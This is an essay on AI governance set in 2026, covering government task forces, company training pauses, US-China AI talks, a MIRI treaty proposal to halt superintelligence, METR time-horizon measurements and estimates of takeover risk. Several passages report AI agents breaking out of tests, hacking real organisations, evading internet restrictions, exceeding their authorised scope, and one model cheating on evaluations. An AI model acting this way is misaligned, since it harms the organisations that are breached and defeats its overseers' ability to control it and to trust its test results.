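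On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. (Trump has ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the name doesn't mean that the force deals only with AI beyond human ability.) Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others. A month later, the Justice Department set up a task force to work with Clayton's force and look for foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters who misuse American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Outside criminals did not cause the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare, so the department's prosecutors are working on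 a different problem from the one that caused the summer's alarm.

The December meeting suggests that Clayton's force at least follows up on the accord. Getting six companies to accept deadlines is a modest achievement, and it would be a bigger one if the force published which companies had missed them.

### Why the companies held back

Companies imposed the most costly restrictions of 2026 on themselves. On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI paused any internal work on its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, that did not meet tighter security controls. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had also paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

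Security concerns best explain these pauses. OpenAI had just found that its agents could leave a test and attack a real company, so continuing as before risked another attack. The first pause came three days before the House letter, so the letter did not cause it. Public anger may have made the pauses longer or more visible, but OpenAI had good reason to stop anyway. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the large run, so the delay seems to have been short.

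OpenAI announced another pause after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where they could operate tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the discovery that agents had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, security was the immediate reason. By then the company was also facing Hawley's questions, the FTC's inquiry and a hearing in Sydney, so its lawyers probably wanted caution as well.

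Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is both a safety problem and a product defect. A business that uses an agent to sort invoices doesn't want it opening payroll records, and would blame OpenAI if it did. OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to drop the release, so we can learn little from the decision about what it would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

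Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, so these steps look mainly like an attempt to fix what went wrong. Liability may also have mattered, because the company would find it harder to call a second such incident an accident.

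Commercial interest better explains a change Anthropic made in February, before any of these incidents. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which says what safeguards its models need, and removed a pledge to pause development on its own if those safeguards were not ready. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. There is a reasonable argument for the change, since a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead, but that is also the situation in which the old pledge was most valuable.

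The August pause shows that Anthropic will stop some work without a pledge. But pausing a few environments for several weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a whole model while competitors release theirs, so the pause doesn't replace the pledge. Employees may have somewhat influenced both companies through the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Coxon's resignation, but so far there is no sign that the wider public did. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in its safeguards, which leaves the decision to OpenAI. In early December, the closest thing to an outside check on such decisions was an auditor, which the company still had until the end of the month to hire.

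### What leverage would look like after the next incident

Another incident of this kind is likely, and the response will be easier to judge because the demands are now clear. The best sign of progress would be an official, rather than the company, ordering a pause and deciding when it ends. That would require a new law in the United States. In Australia, it could follow from the bill due in 2027 if the regulator keeps its independent checks and penalties and gains the power to stop a model's use.

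Faster responses would be a weaker but still useful sign. OpenAI took up to 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. If a company reported the next breach within days because a law required it, and Congress questioned its chief executive under oath within a month, the public would at least learn what had happened while it still cared. A recorded vote on mandatory testing before the end of that session would show that the movement had leverage, particularly if members from both parties said that calls from constituents had persuaded them. Without evidence of that kind, a new rule might have come from frightened officials acting without any pressure from a movement.

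A company could also provide good evidence by delaying a model after an accord auditor or a public campaign objected to it, even though the model was profitable and worked well for customers and a competitor was releasing its own. None of the 2026 pauses clearly fits that description.

Another private framework, another task force and more advice about patching software would be a failed response to the next incident. It would be worse if nobody paid much attention. Americans heard about at least five break-ins by AI agents between July and September, and if the sixth gets less news coverage than the first, people will have grown used to such break-ins.

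## International talks and agreements

Australia's planned regulator could fine OpenAI for what its agents do to Australian websites, but it couldn't stop the company from training its next model in the United States. Many advocates therefore think national rules are not enough. Developers can move to countries with weaker rules, and each government fears that restraining its own companies will help a rival. People who expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable add that it would threaten every country, whoever built it.

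### How far American rules would reach

A law in the United States alone could achieve a lot, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American. A company that moved abroad would still need advanced chips, and the US government already restricts their export. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That restriction was aimed at China, but the US could apply similar rules to an American developer that left to avoid regulation.

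How much an American pause would achieve depends on how far behind Chinese companies are. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The paper comes from MIRI, which wants a treaty, and the estimate describes the gap in 2025. Chinese companies might need longer if they learn a lot from American models, since a pause would leave them no new ones to copy.

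American companies lead Chinese companies by about six months, which leaves room for some rules. If outside testing delayed every American release by two months while development continued, American companies would still be about four months ahead. An American halt lasting years would let Chinese companies take the lead. A campaign for mandatory testing can therefore start with the US government alone, but a campaign for a halt has to win over the Chinese government as well.

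### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks seem to have ended after one round. The two countries tried again in September 2026. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations. This arrangement gives the subject to senior officials who meet often, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could also interrupt the safety talks.

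Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue in Washington soon afterwards, and both governments published nearly identical summaries. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them. The two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a communication channel for incidents. They would hold another exchange "by November 2026" according to the American version, or "in November 2026" according to the Chinese one. Neither quoted passage mentions loss of control, defines an incident or requires either government to report one.

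It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave the date as November 27, and Caixin's essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on November 24, described it as upcoming. No public account of the meeting seems to have appeared by early December. The officials may have met quietly, but if they didn't, the two governments missed the easiest deadline they had set themselves.

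Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is the closest thing in these talks to an explicit mention of loss of control. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

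Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the agreement Bessent described covers many more military operations than the 2024 one, but that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting didn't mention limits on military systems.

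The incident channel is the more promising part of the September agreement, if the two governments can settle how it works. 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides could use the November exchange to define serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. That would go well beyond the published text. Bessent's own list, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), included sharing good practices for testing advanced models before release.

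A government can only warn another about an AI incident if it knows about the incident itself. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need domestic systems requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach. If the breached portal had been Chinese, the channel would have been useless during that time, and Beijing might have discovered the intrusion first and mistaken it for an American attack.

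Some experts doubt the talks can achieve much more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows, partly because China is near enough to the frontier of AI to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Both were judging relations at the time, which a much worse incident could change.

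### The UN, the summits and the G7

Most other international work on AI consists of meetings and declarations. None of the processes in the table binds anyone to limit frontier AI or has a way to check compliance.

| Process | Text and status by early December 2026 | Does it name loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | General Assembly resolution of August 2025; scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 | The resolution speaks only of human oversight |
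| UN scientific panel on AI | Same resolution; 40 experts who summarise research each year | Not in its mandate, though it can study the subject |
| AI summits | Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025), Delhi (2026) | Yes, in the Bletchley declaration |
| G7 | Ministers' declaration of 2026 | No |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Open appeal launched in September 2025 | Yes, as a warning that human control will become harder |

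Of the international forums discussing AI, the UN has the widest membership but probably the weakest mandate. Its resolution excludes military uses of AI and requires its scientific panel to be "non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but can't recommend a ban. The panel's evidence could still be useful, because governments that distrust American companies and each other might accept it, and negotiators need some agreement about the danger before they can agree on limits. Few of the submissions to the Global Dialogue raised loss of control, so there was little pressure on the UN to address it.

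The AI summits began with catastrophic risk and then moved away from it. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. This was the closest the summits came to limiting development, but no one was assigned to check compliance. The Paris statement focused on inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

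The G7 is small enough to agree on details, but it doesn't include China. Its members are mostly rich democracies with their own AI safety institutes or similar bodies, yet their ministers were silent on loss of control. This suggests that the lack of a better forum isn't the only reason governments don't raise the subject.

CeSIA helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its signatories, who include Nobel laureates and former heads of state, ask governments to agree on limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Less than a month before that deadline, no group of governments has announced negotiations on such an agreement. Governments would also have to choose the limits themselves, which is the hardest part of the work.

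Governments can write binding treaties about AI when they want to. The Council of Europe opened one for signature in 2024. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit how capable a model may be.

### What a treaty to halt superintelligence would contain

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose something much more specific, a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models. They admit that the political will for this doesn't exist.

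The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The limit is low enough to stop anyone from training another model at the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The EU's threshold is ten times this limit and California's is a hundred times, and crossing either only gives a developer extra duties.

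A limit on computation becomes less effective as methods improve. The paper cites an estimate that developers need only a third as many operations each year to reach the same level of capability. After five years at that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today (3^5 = 243). The proposal would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. According to the paper, this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research ban is probably the hardest part to verify, because a researcher can test an idea with far less equipment than a data centre contains.

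To enforce the limit, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use and surprise inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 hidden chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, but only a week to reach 10^22. The rule would make a banned run very slow but still allow many smaller experiments in secret.

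Tracking new chips is practical only because so few factories make them, and that number may grow. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they tried to build their own supply, though he thought they were many years behind. American export controls give these companies another reason to build their own supply. The controls may slow China's AI developers now, but they make a later treaty harder to verify, because inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as data centres.

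At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, to check whether a data centre was running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips could later reduce the number of visits, but engineers still have to develop it. The authors accept that inspections could leak sensitive information and that governments could misuse the monitoring, but argue that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a greater danger to freedom.

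The response to a breach would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the offending project. This might work against a small country. Against the United States or China, it could mean a confrontation between nuclear powers, and no higher authority could order either to comply. A government that left the agreement would also still have its chips and could restart quickly. Dismantling the chips might delay such a project by a decade or more, but the proposed agreement keeps them to preserve the benefits of existing AI. A treaty would therefore work mainly by assuring each side that the other wasn't cheating, and would probably fail if either decided that winning was worth the risk.

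### Steps towards a treaty

Scher and colleagues suggest building up to the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. A treaty that was on track would probably go through these steps, roughly in this order:

1. American and Chinese officials hold regular talks on AI risk. They have held one exchange since the talks resumed, and perhaps a second.
2. They define a reportable incident and open a working channel. They have agreed to create the channel, but have published no definition.
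3. Each government makes its own companies report incidents and submit models for testing. The EU and some American states require parts of this, but no American federal law does.
4. The two governments write down a shared limit on development that names loss of control. They have not done this.
5. Each declares its large data centres and lets the other's inspectors visit some of them. They have not done this either.
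6. They ratify a treaty with routine inspections and an agreed response to breaches, and bring in other countries that could build frontier AI. Nobody has begun negotiating one.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* depends on a US-China agreement by 2029, which leaves two or three years for nearly everything on the list. The ozone negotiators went from a framework agreement to binding limits about that quickly, but they didn't need to inspect each other's most valuable technology. In the US, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so it would take about as many Republican votes in the Senate as overriding a veto. A president could sign an executive agreement without that vote, but the next president could abandon it.

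Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Publishing a definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting one would complete much of the second step and give campaigners a specific commitment to hold both governments to. If the governments instead suspended the dialogue over chip controls, the process would return to where it was after the Geneva talks in 2024.

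## Whether institutions keep pace with AI capabilities

An agreement between the United States and China by 2029 would be quick by diplomatic standards, but AI could change a great deal before then. Law takes years to change, while the technology it governs can change within months. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers added such rules during negotiations, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

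*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why faster technology would make this worse. The paper imagines the inventions of 1925 to 2025 arriving within ten years. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier. People wouldn't think any faster and parliaments would keep their usual timetables, so the paper compares that decade to a century of normal technological change in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

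### Measuring how fast AI improves

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. If a model completes half of the tasks that take people an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested three years later, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

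Estimates of the trend depend heavily on which models they include. METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, but 89 days for those released since 2024. Using its previous set of tasks, it had calculated 165 days for models released since 2023. Progress looks faster with the new tasks partly because the estimates for older models fell. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

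*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. In spring 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months. The table shows how much the horizon would grow in two years at each rate.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 24 months |
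|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, historical rate | 210 days | 11-fold |
| METR, models since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 22-fold |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 135 days | 42-fold |
| METR, models since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 48-fold |
| AI Futures Project, spring 2026 | 4 months | 64-fold |
| METR, models since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | nearly 300-fold |

Time horizons may not keep growing as fast as they have recently. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that they have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, but once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets, they can't keep expanding it faster than the budgets themselves.

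### What a two-year delay means

Suppose a law takes 24 months to go from bill to enforcement, about as long as California took from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024 to SB 53 taking effect in January 2026. In that time, the time horizon would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months, roughly the historical rate, and 64-fold if it doubled every four months. A law begun when models could do two days' work would then apply to models that could do about a month's work at the slower rate, or six months' work at the faster one.

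Something similar has already happened in Europe. Between GPT-4's release and August 2026, when the EU gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models, the measured horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours, a 270-fold increase, or about eight doublings. The two figures come from slightly different versions of the measure, but that difference is small compared with the increase.

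Some of the delay comes after a law is signed. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year or so after its signing, and at four months per doubling, the horizon grows about eightfold in that time. Companies need time to prepare, but a year is a long time to publish safety protocols that the largest developers mostly already have.

These multiples don't measure danger, because a model that can do tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous. Some laws also stay useful as models improve. A duty to report a break-in within 72 hours makes as much sense for an agent that can work for a month as for one that can work for an hour. A delay does more harm when a law describes the technology in detail, or when no enforceable rule exists in the meantime.

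### Weaknesses of the measure

METR's tests are close to the limit of what they can measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's warning that it can't measure much beyond 16 hours without new tasks, because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. Cheating adds to the problem, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in June 2026. METR got a horizon of about 11 hours when it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

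In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented new METR evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and said that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving exponentially at some kinds of work but did worse when a task required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI could therefore become very good at writing software well before it can choose a promising research direction.

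Doublings may not be equally hard either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. About three of the eight doublings since GPT-4 fell within the easy range, which makes the whole period a poor guide to future speed. But METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, a horizon of an hour. The next four doublings, to 16 hours, were all beyond the easy range and took about 13 months. Fithian's result is a reason to distrust the long-run average, but it isn't good evidence that progress has slowed.

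The most serious challenge comes from data on real work. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. At the same success rate, METR's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours. Projections based on METR's chart are 33 times higher than OpenAI's real-world figure and 41 times higher than Google's.

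Much of that gap may arise because METR bases its task lengths on a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Even if the projections were cut tenfold to allow for this, they would still be three or four times too high. Naam's point about growth is stronger. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. If the gap had stayed constant at 33-fold, it would mean only that real work lags the chart by five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate.

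If Naam is right, legislators have more time to deal with job losses than METR's chart suggests, because employers need reliable systems. They gain less time to deal with hacking, because an attacker may need only one success. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress inside AI companies may be faster than the public can see. METR investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

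METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems). The overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate from the public report, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed.

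Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for this, which the company crosses when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In August 2026 the company said it didn't believe it had reached the threshold, but in early November it said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already reached the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.

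An official assessment of Anthropic's position in August would therefore have been out of date by November, and a regulator that reviewed companies once a year could have missed the change. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation, in which each acceleration causes the next, would produce superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes no obstacles, which is a strong assumption when models still can't design a useful evaluation. But it shows why a regulator should monitor how fast companies are improving their models, as well as how capable the released models are.

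### If adoption sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) disagree that law has to keep up with capabilities. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took a long time to change the economy. They divide this process into invention (new methods, such as language models), innovation (products that use the methods) and diffusion (people and organisations adopting the products and adapting to them). In slides on the argument, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products. He and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind capability because of institutional and regulatory limits.

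On this view, most legislation has to keep pace with the adoption of AI rather than with the capability gains on METR's chart, and ordinary government can manage that. A hospital that takes five years to approve an AI system for diagnosis gives regulators five years to examine it, however quickly models improve in the meantime.

A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that the argument, even if accepted, doesn't extend to laws on harms from present systems and their near successors, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual impacts don't make AI normal, because a technology can spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it.

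For catastrophic risk, the main difficulty is that some dangers don't depend on customers adopting AI. OpenAI's own test and internal agents, for example, carried out the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins. AI companies also adopt their own models almost immediately. Anthropic employees who used its most capable unreleased model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but the number suggests they used the model heavily.

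Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for hospitals and hiring than for loss of control. Their view would gain support if AI companies automated much of their research without a sudden jump in capability, or if most serious incidents in the next few years came from products already in wide use. The incidents of summer 2026 count against their view.

### Thresholds a regulator can change

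Legislators can help the law keep pace with AI by writing the purpose of a rule into statute and letting a regulator set the technical details. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations for the most powerful models without a new act, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also add a model below the threshold to that group if the model is just as capable. California's SB 53 delegates less. A state department recommends new definitions each year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

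Suppose a regulator needs six months to revise a threshold and a legislature needs two years to pass a law. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow less than threefold in six months and 64-fold in two years.

Delegating the compute threshold to a regulator works only if the regulator knows whether to raise or lower it. Developers need less computation each year for the same performance, so a model that once took 10^25 operations to train could take about 10^24 two years later. To keep covering models of the same ability, the regulator would have to lower the threshold about threefold each year. But the largest training runs have been growing around 4.5-fold a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, so a regulator that wanted to cover only the frontier would have to raise it. A low threshold covers dangerous models that have become cheap to train,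 but it also covers many smaller developers, so an office with 36 people to evaluate models may prefer a high one.

A regulator also needs good measurements. If METR can't say whether a model's time horizon is 11 hours or 270, an official will have trouble defending in court a legal threshold based on that measure. A regulator can adjust only the rules it has, so a computation threshold won't help it deal with a company that uses an unreleased model to speed up its research, unless the law also covers internal use.

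### How the deadline changes the verdict

Whether institutions are keeping pace depends on when the danger arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives a median estimate of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). OpenAI wants to build an AI researcher by March 2028. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not act.

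Institutions are clearly too slow for either Kokotajlo's median date or OpenAI's target. If a federal bill were introduced in January 2027 and took 24 months to become enforceable, its rules would apply from January 2029, just after Kokotajlo's median date. Congress would have time for only one attempt, which a filibuster or veto could block. If OpenAI met its target, regulators would probably have only existing rules to work with by then.

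But Kokotajlo puts half the probability of full automation after the end of 2028, so by his forecast a law enforced from January 2029 would still have a nearly 50% chance of coming first. People who share his view have a strong reason to hurry, but no reason to give up on a law that would miss his median date.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date. Its median expert expected general AI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. That leaves time to pass 11 laws in succession at 24 months each, or for a campaign as slow as the one against the British slave trade. Governments that passed their first frontier AI laws in 2025 would then be well ahead, and the greater danger might be that those laws become outdated but stay in force.

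The experts and Kokotajlo were predicting different things. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical job, but AI could automate its own research without being able to replace a good lawyer. The 2050 date is also hard to reconcile with METR's trend. Even at seven months per doubling, the time horizon would double about 39 times by then, so AI could complete a single task that would take a human billions of years. Anyone who accepts 2050 has to believe either that the trend will slow dramatically or that the time horizon misses something essential about intelligence. Naam's data and METR's tests of judgement partly support the second belief.

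An earlier milestone from the AI Futures Project could help show which forecast is closer. It is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. If no company is near that point by the end of 2028, the early forecasts will look much weaker.

### Scorecards

Several people have tried to grade overall progress on AI safety. Miles Brundage, who then worked at OpenAI, graded humanity on six aspects of AI governance in *Scoring Humanity's Progress on AI Governance* (May 2023). The table shows his grades.

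| What he graded | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding of the stakes | B- | The public supported regulation and policymakers were talking about AI |
| Technical tools for safety | C- | Too few people, and some wasted investment |
| Regulation | C+ | Policymakers had only just begun to pay serious attention |
| Public input into decisions about AI | D+ | Relatively little effort so far |
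| Resilience of society | F | Deepfakes and scams were spreading, and few people were prepared for job losses |
| Steering technology towards defence | D+ | Nearly all the good uses came from the market |

Brundage's grades are forecasts of how good progress would look in hindsight if AGI or superintelligence arrived before 2030 and things continued on their current course. He graded on a curve and would probably never have given an A. He thought shared understanding was a leading indicator of the other five, and new frontier AI laws did follow the attention AI received in 2023. But no one else could reproduce his grades, because he gave no rule for turning evidence into a letter. He gave no overall grade. On the usual American scale, the six average between a D+ and a C-, though the average doesn't show that one of them is an F.

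For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, last published in summer 2026, a panel of outside experts reviews evidence on each frontier company and gives it letter grades in several areas. The index depends less on one person's opinion than Brundage's scorecard does, but the institute that chooses the panel and the areas also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. SaferAI gives companies a percentage score for how well they identify, assess, reduce and oversee risks. Anthropic has the highest score, at 35%. It would gain 24 points by copying every good practice in the industry, but the remaining 41 points depend on practices that no company has adopted.

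Both company scorecards grade safety practices, but neither measures whether anyone is keeping pace with AI capabilities, which requires practices to improve as models do. A company could score 35% two years in a row while its models' time horizon grew eightfold each year, and its customers and neighbours would be less safe. Company grades also show little about governments, because a company may behave well voluntarily and stop when a competitor catches up.

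### What Greenblatt's numbers are worth

Greenblatt first estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under today's weak effort (Plan D) and 7% under a strong international agreement (Plan A). *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that he has since raised the Plan A estimate to about 19%, even for a nearly ideal version of the plan. Strong political will would therefore cut the risk by 58% instead of 84%, which is still a large reduction.

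Greenblatt has a good record on forecasting questions that have been resolved. Zvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Greenblatt ranked second among 413 entrants in a 2025 AI forecasting contest. But he underestimated how much AI research would speed up this year. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, compared with METR's later estimate of about 1.9 for Anthropic.

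Forecasters can learn from questions about next year's models because they soon find out whether they were right. Greenblatt can't check his 45% or 19% estimates this way, because nobody has observed how often civilisations that build superintelligence are taken over by it. The second estimate nearly tripled without any government trying Plan A, which shows how much it depends on his assumptions. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, but this is weak confirmation because he and Greenblatt worked on the plan together. People who doubt that superintelligence is near, or that it could overpower humanity, would start well below 45%.

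The estimates still help show what follows from a set of beliefs. Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, happens at 5–20%. If Plan D is the only alternative, that chance lowers the overall takeover risk by about 1.3 to 5.2 percentage points. A movement that raised the odds of Plan A from 10% to 20% would lower the risk by another 2.6 points. For someone who accepts Greenblatt's figures, that would justify an enormous effort. But by the same figures, most of the risk remains unless governments do something they probably won't do.

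### Signs that institutions are catching up

The most useful way to track the pacing problem would be to record, for each dangerous ability, the dates when a model first showed it, when officials found out, and when a regulator could enforce a rule about it. The record should include unreleased models, because a frontier company could be crossing a threshold like Anthropic's with one of them in the meantime. Over several incidents, the number of days between those dates would show whether governments were getting faster.

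Institutions would be making good progress if the next American law on frontier AI took effect within six months of being signed, or if the AI Office revised its threshold within six months of learning that smaller training runs had become dangerous. It would be even better if a regulator evaluated an unreleased model before its developer used that model to build the next one, because the delivery test requires rules to be enforced ahead of the danger.

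It would be a failure if the AI Office were still using 10^25 operations as its threshold at the end of 2028 without having examined whether that threshold made sense. It would also be a failure if the public learned about the next large acceleration in AI research the way it learned about Anthropic's, from a document written for investors and a report with much of the evidence redacted.
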